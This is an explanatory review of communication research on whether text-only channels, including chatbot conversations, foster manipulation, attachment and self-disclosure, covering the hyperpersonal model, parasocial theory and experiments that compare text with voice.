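# Do text-only channels make manipulation and attachment easier?

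## Text, voice and face: the question and its terms

Text-only channels, such as letters, e-mail, text messages and typed chatbot conversations, carry written words and little else. They leave out most of the signals people otherwise use to judge each other: tone of voice, pauses, facial expression, appearance, the room behind the speaker. Communication researchers call these signals cues, and for about fifty years they have disagreed about what happens between two people when the cues are missing.

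People become close to partners they know only through writing, including romance scammers and AI systems with no face or voice. Writing itself may make people easier to win over. Bonds and frauds may also be common in writing because it is easy to produce and widely used, whatever its effect on any one reader. The difference matters to chatbot designers. If writing itself makes people easier to win over, giving a chatbot a voice should reduce attachment and manipulation. If writing is only easy to produce and widely used, a voice might change nothing or might increase both.

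### What the early theories predicted

The first researchers to study text-based communication expected it to be impersonal. John Short, Ederyn Williams and Bruce Christie published social presence theory in 1976, with teleconferencing in mind. According to Walther's *Theories of Computer-Mediated Communication and Interpersonal Relations*, they held that the fewer kinds of cue a medium transmits, the less warmth and involvement its users feel with one another. Others soon applied the theory to computer messaging and predicted that typed conversation would have less emotional content than speech.

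Media richness theory came out of management research. Daft and Lengel (1986), in *Organizational Information Requirements, Media Richness and Structural Design*, defined richness as "the ability of information to change understanding within a time interval". They ranked face-to-face talk highest, then the telephone, then personal letters and memos, then impersonal documents, then tables of numbers. The ranking depends on how fast the other person can respond, how many cues the medium carries, how personal it is and how varied its language can be. Daft and Lengel thought lean media, those low in the ranking, were good for clear messages and standard data, but not for what they called equivocal matters, where people hold conflicting interpretations and may not know which questions to ask. Their argument did not cover friendship or love, but later researchers applied it to personal relationships,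 which makes sense only if getting to know someone counts as an equivocal task.

In 1987 Mary Culnan and M. Lynne Markus named this family of theories "cues filtered out". Their shared premise is that text has no nonverbal cues, so the social functions those cues normally serve go unfulfilled. In one of these theories, Sproull, Kiesler and their colleagues proposed in 1986 that people who cannot pick up each other's individual traits through a computer turn inward, grow hostile and become resistant to influence. If they were right, text would be a poor tool for manipulation.

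According to the textbook chapter *Interpersonal Communication in Mediated Contexts*, one assumption behind the cues-filtered-out view is that replacing face-to-face talk with technology changes people's feelings and relations in predictable ways. The modern worry that text makes people easier to manipulate rests on the same assumption, but with the effect in the opposite direction.

Strangers do get close in writing, though. Walther, Gay and Hancock (2005), in *How Do Communication and Technology Researchers Study the Internet?*, described an uncanny intimacy in online support groups whose members knew almost nothing about each other beyond a shared illness or loss. False identities are just as old online, and Walther traces public concern about them to at least 1985, before most people had internet access.

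Whether this is surprising depends on how closely one ties a social function to a particular cue. Walther and colleagues contrast theorists who hold that certain functions require certain cues with others who think a different signal could do the same job, provided someone works out what the original signal was for. Nardi and Whittaker took the first position in 2002, when they argued that colleagues have to meet in person before they can form a bond. An example of the second is an instant messenger that shows who is logged on, which roughly replaces a glance across the office to see who is there.

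Social information processing theory, which Joseph Walther put forward in 1992, belongs with the more permissive position. Walther assumed that people want to form impressions of each other and be liked, whatever the medium. When they cannot smile or lean forward, they convey the same social content through what they write, how they phrase it and when they send it, and readers learn to pick it up. Relationships therefore form in text too, but more slowly, because each exchange carries less information about the person.

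How quickly people get to know each other by text affects what a study finds. Suppose an hour of typing conveys a quarter as much about someone as an hour of talking in person. Two strangers who type for four hours would then know each other about as well as two who talk for one. A researcher who compares the pairs after an hour will conclude that text is cold, while one who gives the typists four hours will find no difference. Walther concedes that the theory is unclear about where the delay comes from. Typed words may carry less per exchange, or people may write to each other in scattered bursts. If only the bursts matter, a pair who type without a break should not lag at all.

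The theory explains how text could match meeting in person, but not how it could do better. Walther's later hyperpersonal model is the best-known account of how text could have an advantage. Walther is therefore both a party to the dispute and its main reviewer, which matters when weighing the verdict that the older theories have mostly lost support.

### Persuasion, manipulation and attachment

Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does through communication, whether by fair or unfair means. Manipulation is a narrower term for influence that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses or feelings, against their interests or without their awareness. A doctor who uses accurate figures to convince a hesitant patient to get vaccinated is persuading them. It is manipulation if a stranger gets money from someone by inventing a sick daughter. An experiment in which people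 read honest arguments and change their opinions is evidence about persuasion, and applying its results to manipulation requires a further inference.

Attachment is a bond in which a person seeks out a partner for comfort and feels distress when separated. It can form without anyone trying to influence anyone. Emotional dependence, the feeling of needing the chatbot and being upset without it, is the part of attachment that a questionnaire can measure. A channel might well make one of these outcomes easier and another harder. Long, detailed arguments could work best in text while comfort works best in a warm voice, so whether text is "stronger" would depend on the outcome.

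People most often describe bonds with chatbots as "parasocial". In 1956 the sociologists Donald Horton and Richard Wohl described how television viewers come to feel that they know a performer personally. They characterised the encounter as "one-sided, non-dialectical, controlled by the performer, and not susceptible of mutual development", a passage that Banks (2026) takes as a starting point in *Ghosting the Machine*. A parasocial relationship is a lasting bond of this kind with a figure who does not know about it or cannot return it. Schramm, in *Parasocial Interactions and Relationships*, explains that the one-sidedness comes from the technology, which carries the performer's actions to the viewer but not the viewer's reactions to the performer.

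Communication with a chatbot goes both ways, and Banks argues that this alone rules out the label "parasocial". Each turn of the conversation depends on the one before, the user steers as much as the machine does, and most chatbots have to reply. A television viewer could also stop watching without any obligation, whereas some chatbot users put in effort and feel responsible for keeping their companion going. General usage, however, has moved towards applying the term to AI. Cambridge Dictionary chose "parasocial" as its word of the year for 2025, with a definition that covers bonds with AI, according to the University of Cambridge's *Why people form parasocial relationships* (2025). In *Is Interaction Between Human and Artificial Intelligence-Driven Agents (Para)Social?*, Liu (2025) reviewed the studies that apply the term to AI and found that they tend to misread it on this point of reciprocity.

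The obvious objection is that a chatbot answers its user but does not care about them. Banks responds that plenty of human relationships are lopsided, such as that of parent and child, and that people attribute inner lives to their dogs without anyone calling the relationship parasocial. Banks deliberately uses a thin definition of reciprocity, as exchanges in which each side's move depends on the other's. That definition is clear, but a chess program meets it too, and few people would say that a chess program returns a player's affection. The term "parasocial" therefore partly fits chatbots. Unlike a newsreader, a chatbot takes in what the user tells it, but it remains doubtful whether it can return the user's attachment.

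The concept fits chatbots poorly in the respect that matters for manipulation, because a chatbot can adjust what it says to each person, including to whatever that person has just confessed, while a television performer says the same thing to everybody. Horton and Wohl were also writing about radio, film and television, and Schramm notes that television, with its sound and pictures, ought to be especially good at creating the illusion of a face-to-face meeting. Anyone who uses their idea to explain why text is seductive is therefore relying on a theory about voices and faces.

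### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who say that text makes manipulation and attachment easier may mean any of the following:

- The channel claim: with the same partner, the same words and the same amount of time, text has a stronger effect on a person than voice or a face would.
- The reach claim: text lets one operator talk to more people, or hide who they are.
- The prevalence claim: text is simply where most AI conversation and most fraud happens.

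The reach and prevalence claims can both be true while the channel claim is false. In a hypothetical town, ten swindlers all tell the same story. By phone, a swindler can work on 20 people a month, and one in ten sends money. By text, a swindler can paste in prepared lines and run twenty chats at once, reaching 400 people a month. Each target spends as long in conversation as they would have on the phone, but only one in fifty sends money. A swindler therefore gets 2 victims a month by phone or 8 by text, so nine of the ten choose text. Together they defraud 72 people a month by text and 2 by phone. About 97% of the cases are text cases, but a person is five times as likely to lose money in a phone conversation as in a text one.

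Testing whether text makes manipulation and attachment easier requires comparing how often each occurs per conversation, in comparable conversations across channels. Counts of victims or attached chatbot users cannot settle the question, because they also depend on the number of conversations. Police files would therefore look much the same whether or not text is the more potent channel.

Concealment is harder to classify, but it belongs with the reach claim. A man of fifty can pose as a woman of thirty in writing but not on the phone in his own voice, so text does work better for him per conversation. But this comparison changes the apparent partner as well as the channel, because only the person reading his messages thinks they are talking to a woman of thirty. Text would lose this advantage if he found an accomplice with a suitable voice, and may also lose it once software can produce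 a convincing voice for anyone.

### What a fair test has to hold constant

A test of whether text-only channels make manipulation and attachment easier has to assign people to text, voice or video at random, because people who choose text differ from people who don't. Walther describes work by Scott Caplan on people whose anxiety about face-to-face contact draws them to online conversation, where they have more control over how they come across. If such people also attach more readily, a survey of people who chose their own channel would find more attachment among text users even if text itself had no effect.

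A fair comparison of channels must use the same person or AI model in each, with the same apparent identity and goal. Voice and face must also be added one at a time. A talking avatar adds both to a text chat, along with whatever the character's looks suggest about age, sex and status, so a difference between avatar and text could come from any of these.

It is difficult to compare voice and text fairly while holding the words constant. In a 2005 comparison of voice and typed chat, Epley and Kruger had voice interviewers question a real person, while chat interviewers received typed transcripts of answers that somebody had spoken to a different interviewer. This kept the wording identical. Walther and two colleagues objected that people who type know their tone will not carry, so they write differently to make up for it. Transcribed speech lacks those adjustments. Experiments with language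 models can have the reverse problem. A speech synthesiser can read aloud exactly the reply that another participant sees on a screen, but sentences written to be read silently may sound stilted when spoken.

There are two legitimate ways to compare channels. One keeps the words identical, which isolates the effect of the cues themselves, and this is the effect the channel claim is about. The other lets each partner write and talk as people normally would in each channel, which measures the total effect of switching. That is closer to what a company wants to know before it adds a voice to its product. A study should make clear which comparison it ran.

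Comparing channels over equal time raises a similar difficulty. Two people typing exchange fewer words in ten minutes than two people talking, while a language model can fill a screen in seconds and most people read faster than people speak. In the same time, human text therefore delivers less content than speech, and AI text delivers more. Studies have to either equalise or measure throughput, the amount of content delivered per unit of time. Very short sessions between strangers also raise the problem of speed from social information processing theory, and Walther criticises persuasion experiments for this. In the same review, he objects to using brief, scripted live chat to stand in for e-mail. Someone writing an e-mail can spend an hour on a paragraph and someone in a live chat cannot, so results from one may not apply to the other.

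The other channels people have available also matter. Felipe Korzenny proposed in 1978 that people feel closer through a given medium when they have fewer alternatives to it. If he was right, participants who know they could have had a video call will be less satisfied with text than participants who never had the option, even when they exchange the same messages.

Finally, the test has to last long enough for the outcome to occur. Opinions can change within minutes, but attachment includes distress at separation, and an hour in a laboratory is too short for someone to form a bond and then miss their partner.

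## The hyperpersonal model: how text can make a partner seem better

According to social information processing theory, relationships conducted in text can eventually become as close as spoken ones. Walther (1996), in *Computer-Mediated Communication*, argued that people who only write to each other can become even fonder and closer than they would have in person, and called such communication hyperpersonal. The model has four parts: the sender, the receiver, the channel, and the feedback between the two people. If the model is right, text can make a partner seem better than they are even when neither person lies.

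An invented exchange shows how the parts of the model fit together. Colin and Hannah, who have never met, belong to a forum for amateur beekeepers. Colin drafts a message complaining about two colonies that starved because he forgot to feed them. He deletes it and writes instead: "Lost two hives this winter, starting again in April. How did yours do?" Hannah replies that hers barely survived, and that he must be a patient man. Colin had shouted at his son an hour before reading this. He waits until the house is quiet, then answers that bees don't leave you much choice, and asks how she got started. She writes four paragraphs about her late father, whose hives she took over. Colin spends most of an evening on a gentle, funny reply, which ends by asking what her father would have made of the new queen.

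### The four parts

Colin controls almost everything Hannah knows about him. He uses that control for selective self-presentation, which means choosing and editing what one reveals so that the other person sees only the favourable parts. He writes about his hobby and his fresh start but leaves out the rest, including his forgetfulness and temper, so what Hannah reads is true but incomplete. In person, she would also have noticed his clothes and his habit of interrupting.

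Some unflattering signals disappear from text without anyone trying to hide them. Walther, DeAndrea and Tong (2010), in *Computer-Mediated Communication Versus Vocal Communication and the Attenuation of Pre-Interaction Impressions*, had the same students answer interview questions over a microphone and in typed chat. The students produced about six false starts and filled pauses such as "um" per interview when speaking, and fewer than two when typing. But writing exposes other weaknesses. Scott and Fullwood (2020), in *Does recent research evidence support the hyperpersonal model of online impression management?*, review studies in which text-speak made writers seem less intelligent and less employable, and language errors made people on dating sites less attractive. Selective self-presentation fails when someone writes badly, or when the reader has another source of information about the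 writer, such as a neighbour.

Hannah contributes idealisation, filling gaps in what she knows about a partner with flattering guesses. She concludes from one sentence about dead bees that the man who wrote it is patient. Walther describes interviews with online daters who similarly judged a stranger's character from spelling mistakes and the time a message arrived. According to AURA Lab's *Hyperpersonal Model*, a university teaching summary, Hancock and Dunham found in 2001 that people who had met through a computer formed less detailed but more extreme impressions of each other than people who had met in person.

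An impression based on little information can be extreme in either direction. If Colin had opened with a sneer, Hannah might have exaggerated that too. Idealisation therefore needs a favourable first clue and nothing that contradicts it. Scott and Fullwood note that conflicting information on someone's social media page makes others like them less and feel more uncertain.

Writing gives Colin time to delete a draft, wait for a better mood and spend an evening on three paragraphs without Hannah seeing any of this work. Walther also proposed that writers can give more attention to wording because they don't have to watch the other person's face or manage their own. Their messages should therefore be warmer and better judged than what they could say aloud. A live chat in which a long silence looks rude would remove much of this advantage.

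Walther tested the editing claim in 2007 by recording students' keystrokes as they wrote to someone they believed to be a professor, another college student or a high-school student. In general, students edited more when they found the partner more desirable, and raters judged the more heavily edited messages more affectionate. But men edited most, and wrote most warmly, to a high-school boy whom few people in a pretest had wanted as a partner. The experiment shows that people edit to be pleasant, but because every participant typed, it doesn't show that editing makes them better liked than speaking would. An experiment by Duthler, which Scott and Fullwood cite, comes closer to testing this because it compared text with speech. Independent judges rated students' requests for a meeting with a professor as more polite by e-mail than by voicemail. Neither medium requires the student to talk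 to the professor live, so the chance to edit is a plausible explanation for the difference.

Walther originally thought that delay also gave people time for sociable talk, which meetings held under time pressure leave no room for. This idea has held up less well. Researchers found that people in live chat rooms and online games were sociable almost at once, and players of one sword-fighting game typed more social remarks than game-related ones even during duels.

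Feedback links the model's other three parts. Hannah tells Colin that he is patient, he likes hearing it, and his next message sounds more patient than he really is. Psychologists call this behavioural confirmation. One person's expectation changes how they treat another person, who then starts to behave as expected. In a classic 1977 experiment, Snyder, Tanke and Berscheid showed men a photograph of an attractive or unattractive woman and told them they were about to talk to her. The experimenters had actually paired the photographs with the women at random. Outside raters who listened to the recordings still judged the women's personalities differently depending on which photograph the man had seen.

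Those conversations took place by telephone, so the feedback does not need text, but text may change how people explain the result. *Inventing Partners in Computer-Mediated Communication* (Walther and Tong, 2014) describes an experiment in which men talked to a woman by phone or typed chat after hearing, falsely, that she was in a bad mood or had a negative personality. Men who expected a bad mood made an effort to be friendly, and the women, who knew nothing of this, tended to respond in kind. Men on the phone were more likely to credit their own efforts, while men in the chat were more likely to conclude that the woman was being nice because she liked them. Walther and Tong attribute this difference to a common belief that typing is too weak a medium to change anyone's mood.

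This is probably the model's most relevant result for anyone worried about manipulation. Someone who doesn't realise that their own warmth drew out the other person's will take that warmth as evidence of how the other person feels. Hannah, for example, has no idea that her compliment prompted Colin's patience. The loop would stop if Colin ignored the compliment, or if Hannah saw that he was acting patient in response to it.

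Feedback may also change how Colin sees himself. In *The Effect of Feedback on Identity Shift in Computer-Mediated Communication*, Walther, Liang and colleagues (2011) asked people to answer questions as if they were extraverts or introverts, either on a blog or in a private form. Those who then received feedback confirming the performance rated their own personalities as more extreme in that direction than those who received none. The study was partly a response to critics who asked whether the model's four parts depend on one another. Self-presentation and feedback together had a larger effect than self-presentation alone. Few earlier studies had tested two parts at once, but this one had no voice condition.

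### Shared identity and the expectation of meeting again

The model applies to typed conversations between people who know little about each other beforehand, have no other source of information about each other, and expect the contact to continue. Walther found in 1994 that assigning people to long or short partnerships had a larger effect on those who typed to each other than on those who met in person, both on whether they expected further contact and on how much affinity they then felt. This is probably because people who meet face to face usually assume they might run into each other again, whereas someone known only through text can disappear.

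A shared identity helps too. A separate theory, the social identity model of deindividuation effects (SIDE), explains why. Deindividuation means losing sight of oneself and others as distinct individuals. Martin Lea and Russell Spears, who set out the model in 1992, argued that people who can't see each other stop attending to personal differences, and that if a group membership is on their minds, they judge each other as members of that group. On this account, Hannah is drawn to Colin because she is thinking of herself as a beekeeper and he is one too, so she would have been equally drawn to any other civil beekeeper.

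In the typical SIDE experiment, researchers put small groups into a text chat and show half of the groups photographs of their members. They also tell some groups to look for what makes the group distinctive, and others to look for what makes each person distinctive. Attraction is highest in groups that see no photographs and think of themselves as a group.

SIDE's proponents have had to revise several claims, as Walther recounts. Broad categories such as nationality or college subject produced weaker effects than membership of the small group in the experiment. In a 2009 study, Wang, Walther and Hancock split anonymous four-person groups into two camps and told one member of each group to be friendly or unfriendly. The others judged that member mostly by this behaviour, regardless of camp. SIDE's proponents now accept that people can get to know each other as individuals through anonymous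 text. SIDE can explain why a newcomer to a forum gets a warm welcome, but it can't easily explain attachment to one person, such as why Hannah would miss Colin and not just the forum.

*Group and Interpersonal Effects in International Computer-Mediated Collaboration* (Walther, 1997) combined the two theories. Walther reasoned that people are friendly when they expect a long association and businesslike when they expect a short one, and that a group identity magnifies either tendency. He predicted that people with a group identity would feel positively about their partners if they expected a long association and negatively if they expected a short one, while people with an individual identity would lean neither way.

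An experiment tested this with fifty-four students in the American Midwest and in England, who worked in ten groups of five or six. Each group reviewed articles together by e-mail in two assignments of about two weeks. Half the groups knew that they would keep the same partners for both assignments. Some students had instructions to notice what made their group distinctive, and others to notice what made each individual distinctive. Afterwards the students used nine-point scales to rate their partners overseas, whom they had never seen, and their partners at their own university, whom they could meet in person.

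| Partners rated | Prediction | Affection | Social attractiveness | Physical attractiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseas, long-term, group identity | +1 | 6.03 | 6.11 | 5.13 |
| Overseas, long-term, individual identity | 0 | 5.62 | 5.92 | 4.78 |
| Overseas, short-term, individual identity | 0 | 5.67 | 6.04 | 4.98 |
| Overseas, short-term, group identity | −1 | 5.02 | 5.14 | 4.31 |
| Own university, all conditions | none | 5.68 | 5.99 | 4.90 |

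The overseas ratings follow the prediction, with statistically significant results on all three measures. Even students' ratings of the looks of partners they had never seen varied with how long they expected to work together. This is good evidence that the circumstances of a typed relationship affect how people see their partners.

The study is much weaker evidence that e-mail beats meeting in person. On affection, the best e-mail condition scored 0.35 points above the average for local partners, and the worst scored 0.66 below it. The fairer comparison is with local partners in long-term groups, who averaged 5.92 on affection and 6.32 on social attractiveness. Against them, the e-mail advantage nearly disappears on affection and reverses on social attractiveness. The three-way test that compared overseas with local partners found no significant difference, which Walther attributed partly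 to the small sample. Walther also assigned conditions to whole groups but analysed the students as individuals. With only two or three groups per condition, one unusually friendly group could have moved a result. Walther and colleagues later cited the study as showing that online partners become more affectionate and attractive than face-to-face members of the same groups, which is more than these averages support.

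### Do first impressions survive a typed conversation?

Idealisation requires a first impression to outlast the conversation that follows. Epley and Kruger (2005) tested whether first impressions last in interviews. Each interviewer saw a fake profile that made the other person look bright or dim, then asked six set questions. Some interviewers heard the answers, while those in the chat condition read transcripts of spoken answers. By the end, the planted impression had worn off among interviewers who heard the answers but persisted among those who read them, mainly because readers who expected a dim partner still rated him as dim. A second experiment, on how outgoing people seemed, had the same result.

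Walther, DeAndrea and Tong thought the transcripts and the ban on small talk caused this. According to their own footnote, Epley and Kruger also ran a version in which real people typed the answers and found no difference, so the transcripts can't be the whole explanation. But that version kept the ban on small talk.

In their replication, 19 men each answered questions twice, once by microphone and once in live chat, and the interviewers could say what they liked. The bright profile showed a professionally dressed Asian-American student with a double major in physics and philosophy and top marks. The dim one showed a white student in a Metallica T-shirt who studied hospitality management and had been the star of his school football team. Chat interviewers rated the men's intelligence at 5.50 on a seven-point scale after the bright profile and 4.67 after the dim one. Voice interviewers rated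 it at 4.88 and 4.52.

Walther and colleagues concluded that chat is as good as voice at reducing false expectations and sometimes better at conveying a good impression. Their averages support the second claim more than the first. The planted impression left a statistically significant gap of 0.83 points in chat and a nonsignificant gap of 0.36 by voice. Epley and Kruger had found the same pattern in 2005, but their gap came from text preserving a bad impression, while this one seemed to come from text inflating a good one.

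The statistical test behind the claim that typists seemed smarter is also weak. It compared only the two extremes, men with the bright profile in chat and men with the dim profile by voice, so the profile alone could produce a positive result even if the channel made no difference. With eight to eleven interviewers in each condition, the study is too small to settle the question.

Two other findings from the project fit the older theory that people adapt to text. Interviewees gave more separate answers and reasons in chat than by voice, about 17 per interview compared with 14. The more a typist wrote, the further the interviewer's opinion moved from the fake profile (a correlation of 0.55), while the amount a speaker said made no difference. A false impression in text can therefore change, but the other person has to write enough to change it. Colin chooses which messages to send, and Hannah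 would need many unguarded ones to find out about his temper.

The second experiment, with 48 students and photographs chosen to suggest an outgoing or a shy woman, did not support the hyperpersonal model. Interviewers rated women as equally outgoing in chat and by voice, and the photograph had about the same influence on the ratings in both.

### Comparisons of felt closeness

In experiments where people rate how close they feel to a partner, they mostly report feeling closer when they speak than when they type. Sherman, Michikyan and Greenfield (2013), in *The effects of text, audio, video, and in-person communication on bonding*, recruited 58 young women in pairs of close friends and had each pair talk in person, by video, by audio and by instant message. The friends felt closest in person, then by video, then by audio, and least close by instant message.

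Amit Kumar and Nicholas Epley, who also ran the interviews, published a larger test in 2021. In a field experiment, they asked 200 people to get back in touch with an old friend, according to UT Austin's *Phone Calls Create Stronger Bonds Than Text-Based Communications*. Most participants expected a phone call to be more awkward than an e-mail. Kumar and Epley then randomly assigned each of them to phone or e-mail. Those who phoned reported a significantly stronger bond and felt no more awkward. The British Psychological Society points out that the comparison covers only participants who managed to reach their friend. If nervous callers gave up more often than nervous e-mailers, the result would overstate the benefit of phoning. A call also usually contains more conversation than an e-mail.

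The second experiment partly avoids both problems. Kumar and Epley assigned strangers to live text chat, audio or video and gave them personal questions to ask each other, such as whether they could describe a time they had cried in front of someone. Participants had predicted that the medium would make no difference. Those who talked felt significantly more connected than those who typed, and UT Austin reports that the voice itself seemed to matter, even without a picture. This is close to a direct test of the channel claim for strangers, and the result counts against it.

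Other studies found similar results. Oviedo and Fox Tree (2021) cite an experiment by Okdie and colleagues in which people who first talked face to face thought better of their partners than people who first typed. They also cite Holtzman and colleagues, who found that support from a friend improved people's mood more in person than by text. In an experiment by Susan Sprecher that Scott and Fullwood describe, pairs who started by text liked each other less than pairs who started by audio, video or in person, but the difference disappeared after a second conversation, which every pair had by video. This shows that starting by text does little lasting harm, but not whether more texting would have closed the gap.

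Some results are neutral or favour text. In a 2008 experiment, Walther and Bazarova found that groups with only one medium available felt equally close whether they met by chat, voice, video or face to face. Chat did worse only when the group also used a richer medium. This may help explain the results for the old friends, who all knew that they could have phoned. It does less to explain the results for Kumar and Epley's strangers, who each used a single medium. Walther and colleagues cite experiments by Ramirez and co-workers in which online pairs liked each other more than pairs who met in person. Scott and Fullwood's review includes one dating experiment in which text had an advantage over video before a first meeting.

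Scott and Fullwood also cite a 2007 experiment by Antheunis, Valkenburg and Peter as support for the model, because typing led people to ask more questions and reveal more about themselves, which raised attraction. Walther reports that the same experiment found no significant difference in attraction between typing and talking in person. If text raises attraction in this way but overall attraction stays the same, something else about text is probably lowering it.

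Many of the unfavourable results may not count against the hyperpersonal model. Close friends have few gaps to fill with flattering guesses. Strangers in a laboratory may not expect to meet again, and live chat gives them little time to edit their messages. Walther named these conditions in advance, so this defence is reasonable. But it leaves the much narrower claim that text can produce unusual closeness between people who begin with a good impression of each other, expect to stay in contact and can't check up on each other. For conversation in general, the evidence favours the view that hearing a voice brings people closer than typing does.

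### What the two reviews keep and revise

Two reviews from 2020 assess the model and differ on what it needs. Walther and Whitty (2020), in *Language, Psychology, and New New Media*, keep all four parts. They explain that the original focus on plain text reflected the internet of the 1990s, list the settings that still meet the model's conditions, and extend its principles to social media that mix text with pictures and video.

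Scott and Fullwood are more critical of the model, though they agree that it still holds in many situations, especially text-only ones. They want its proponents to modify it or define its limits. They object that writers often make a bad impression despite having time to edit, and that studies disagree about whether people disclose more in text. The model also depends on missing cues, many of which photographs and video restore. Readers can also see what other people post about someone, and they give it more weight than what that person says about themselves.

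But their version of the model is narrower than Walther's. The principles they list are control over self-presentation, delay, physical distance and spare attention, which all concern the sender and the channel. They leave out idealisation and feedback. The verdict therefore applies mainly to how well people manage their own image, and less to what readers like Hannah add themselves.

Walther and Whitty illustrate the model with deceptive online romances, including current romance scams, where a stranger with an attractive profile writes for weeks to someone who hopes to meet them. These cases fit the model's conditions well, but neither examples of successful deception nor counts of victims can show whether the same stranger would have been more successful by phone.

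## Whether people reveal more in text

Within a few messages, Hannah had written four paragraphs about her late father to a man she had never met. Psychologists call this self-disclosure, or sharing personal information about oneself. If people disclose more in text, both attachment and manipulation could become easier, because disclosure brings people closer and gives a manipulator information to use.

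The link between confiding and closeness is well established among people. *From Perception to Behavior* (Jiang, Bazarova and Hancock, 2013) cites a 1994 meta-analysis by Collins and Miller, which statistically pooled earlier studies. It found that people like those who confide in them, confide more in those they already like, and like someone more after confiding in them. If confiding has the same effect with a chatbot, users could grow fonder of it just by telling it things, even if it offers little in return.

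Disclosure also shows a partner where someone is vulnerable. Suppose Hannah mentions that she inherited her father's house along with his hives, and that she finds Sundays lonely. A friend could use this to decide when to call, but a swindler could also use it to work out roughly what she owns and when to ask for money. It is less clear how much ordinary openness online raises a person's risk. *Online Self-Disclosure of Personal Information and Interpersonal Cybervictimization* (2026) reports that studies have produced conflicting results, partly because they define and measure disclosure in different ways, although people widely assume that openness makes them better targets.

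### Why text might make people more open

One explanation is visual anonymity. Adam Joinson argued in 2001 that people who can't be seen pay more attention to their own thoughts and feelings and less to their public image. A related explanation is that people fear judgement less. Joinson and Paine, in *Self-disclosure, Privacy and the Internet*, mention the comparison with strangers on a train, who can confess things because they will never see each other again. That comparison doesn't fit easily with the hyperpersonal model, in which people grow close in text partly because they expect the contact to continue.

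In 2002, Lisa Tidwell and Joseph Walther proposed a third cause, that people reveal more in text because they lack other ways to reduce their uncertainty about each other. Strangers who meet in person can learn a lot by looking and listening. If Colin and Hannah meet over text, he can't see whether she wears a wedding ring, so he has to ask, and her answer counts as disclosure.

These explanations make different predictions. If invisibility is the cause, adding a camera to a typed chat should make people more guarded. If the cause is less fear of judgement, people should open up whenever they think nobody is judging them, even to a partner with a face and a voice. If the cause is a lack of other information, people who are typing should ask more questions, and those questions should explain why they reveal more.

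### Experiments with pairs of strangers

Joinson's experiments supported visual anonymity as a reason people disclose more in text. In the first, people disclosed significantly more in live typed chat than face to face. In the second, everyone typed, but some participants also had a video link. Those with the link disclosed about as much as people who met in person, while those without it disclosed significantly more.

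Antheunis, Valkenburg and Peter (2007), in *Computer-Mediated Communication and Interpersonal Attraction*, got a different result from a similar comparison. They asked 81 male-female pairs of students who were strangers to get to know each other as well as they could. Some pairs talked in person for 12 minutes. Others typed for 24 minutes, with or without a webcam. Afterwards the students rated how much their partner had told them about relationships, love, physical appearance, secrets and going out. Students who typed reported more disclosure than those who met in person, but the webcam made no difference.

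Giving typists twice as long seems fair, because in an experiment by Jiang and colleagues typed conversations averaged 21.5 minutes and spoken ones 9.5, even though the scripted partner used about the same number of words in each. A better explanation for the conflict with Joinson may be that he scored transcripts, whereas Antheunis and colleagues relied on participants' ratings. Their instructions also gave everybody a reason to ask personal questions, whether or not they could see their partner. Invisibility may also matter only when combined with certain other conditions. *The benign online disinhibition effect* describes an experiment that varied anonymity, invisibility and lack of eye contact separately, and found that total disclosure depended on how the three were combined.

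The evidence for questions is more consistent. Schouten, Valkenburg and Peter (2009), in *An Experimental Test of Processes Underlying Self-Disclosure in Computer-Mediated Communication*, tested four possible causes of the extra disclosure: control over self-presentation, perceived similarity, self-awareness and direct questioning. Only direct questioning explained it. The study had the same number of mixed-sex pairs in the same three conditions as the earlier paper, so it is probably a second analysis of the same experiment rather than independent confirmation.

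It is less certain that the extra disclosure made anyone more attractive. Antheunis and colleagues tested this with a z-value, which measures how far a result lies from what chance would produce, and got 1.70 for disclosure and 1.81 for questions. Both values fall below the usual threshold of 1.96, but the researchers counted them as significant using a threshold of 0.97.

Tidwell and Walther had 158 students talk in mixed-sex pairs, either in person or by computer. Those who typed asked more questions and disclosed more. Joinson and Paine report that the typists' questions and disclosures were also more intimate, because they skipped the usual small talk. But Jiang and colleagues argue that the study doesn't show that text made disclosures more intimate, because by their reading the few disclosures in the deepest category all came from people who met in person.

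They also object that Tidwell and Walther's measure of depth treated facts as shallow, opinions as deeper and emotions as deepest. Under that scheme, revealing a criminal conviction would count as a shallow disclosure and revealing a fondness for spring mornings as a deep one.

### Why the same confession can seem more intimate in text

Jiang and colleagues tested how people respond when a partner confides in them. Each student worked with a woman who was secretly part of the research team, either face to face or by instant messenger, on a list of survival tips for new college students. She gave everyone the same tips, but supported two of them with personal stories about her parents' divorce and her weight for half the students, and with impersonal reasons for the rest. The analysis covered 79 students.

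| Channel and partner's reasons | Student's disclosures | How intimate her disclosures seemed | Student's disclosures coded as more intimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| In person, impersonal | 2.57 | 2.74 | 7% |
| In person, personal | 3.13 | 5.10 | 7% |
| Text, impersonal | 3.28 | 2.34 | 3% |
| Text, personal | 4.23 | 5.72 | 16% |

Adjusted for how much they said, students made more disclosures in text whether or not their partner confided first. Averaged across both kinds of partner, 7% of disclosures in each channel were of the more intimate kind. Text led to more intimate disclosures only when the partner had confided first. Jiang and colleagues think readers overestimate how intimate a typed confession is, then try to match it. If both people do this, each reply could be more intimate than the last, but the experiment couldn't test that because the partner followed a script.

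The effect is also smaller than "16% against 7%" suggests. Coders gave 91% of all disclosures the lowest intimacy score, and "more intimate" means anything above it. The difference in how intimate the partner's stories seemed was marginal, with a p-value of 0.07 on a two-sided test. The researchers also trained the partner to keep a neutral expression, which may have made the in-person condition colder than real life. A personal story, such as one about her parents' divorce, may not seem like confiding when she tells it with a blank face.

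Questionnaires from the same experiment, reported earlier in *The disclosure-intimacy link in computer-mediated communication* (Jiang, Bazarova and Hancock, 2011), suggest why typed confessions bring people closer. When Hannah writes about her father, Colin could decide that she tells everyone such things, that the subject of beekeeping brought it up, or that she told him because of something between the two of them. Participants who communicated by text gave the last kind of explanation more often, and it fully accounted for the greater intimacy they felt after a personal disclosure.

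*Self-disclosure and liking in computer-mediated communication* (2017) supports this account of why disclosure leads to liking. But readers who attributed a disclosure to the relationship did not disclose more in return. Colin might therefore feel closer to Hannah without telling her more about himself, which would suit a manipulator who wants to seem open better than it would suit a lonely user.

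### Amount, share and depth

The largest body of evidence seems to show that people do not reveal more in text. Ruppel, Gross and colleagues (2017), in *Reflecting on Connecting*, pooled studies that compared disclosure through computers with disclosure in person, and found that people disclosed more in person. The size of the gap depended on how researchers measured disclosure, whether the study was a survey or an experiment, and whether people communicated by text or video. Ruppel and colleagues did not identify conversation length as a factor, although social information processing theory predicts that it matters.

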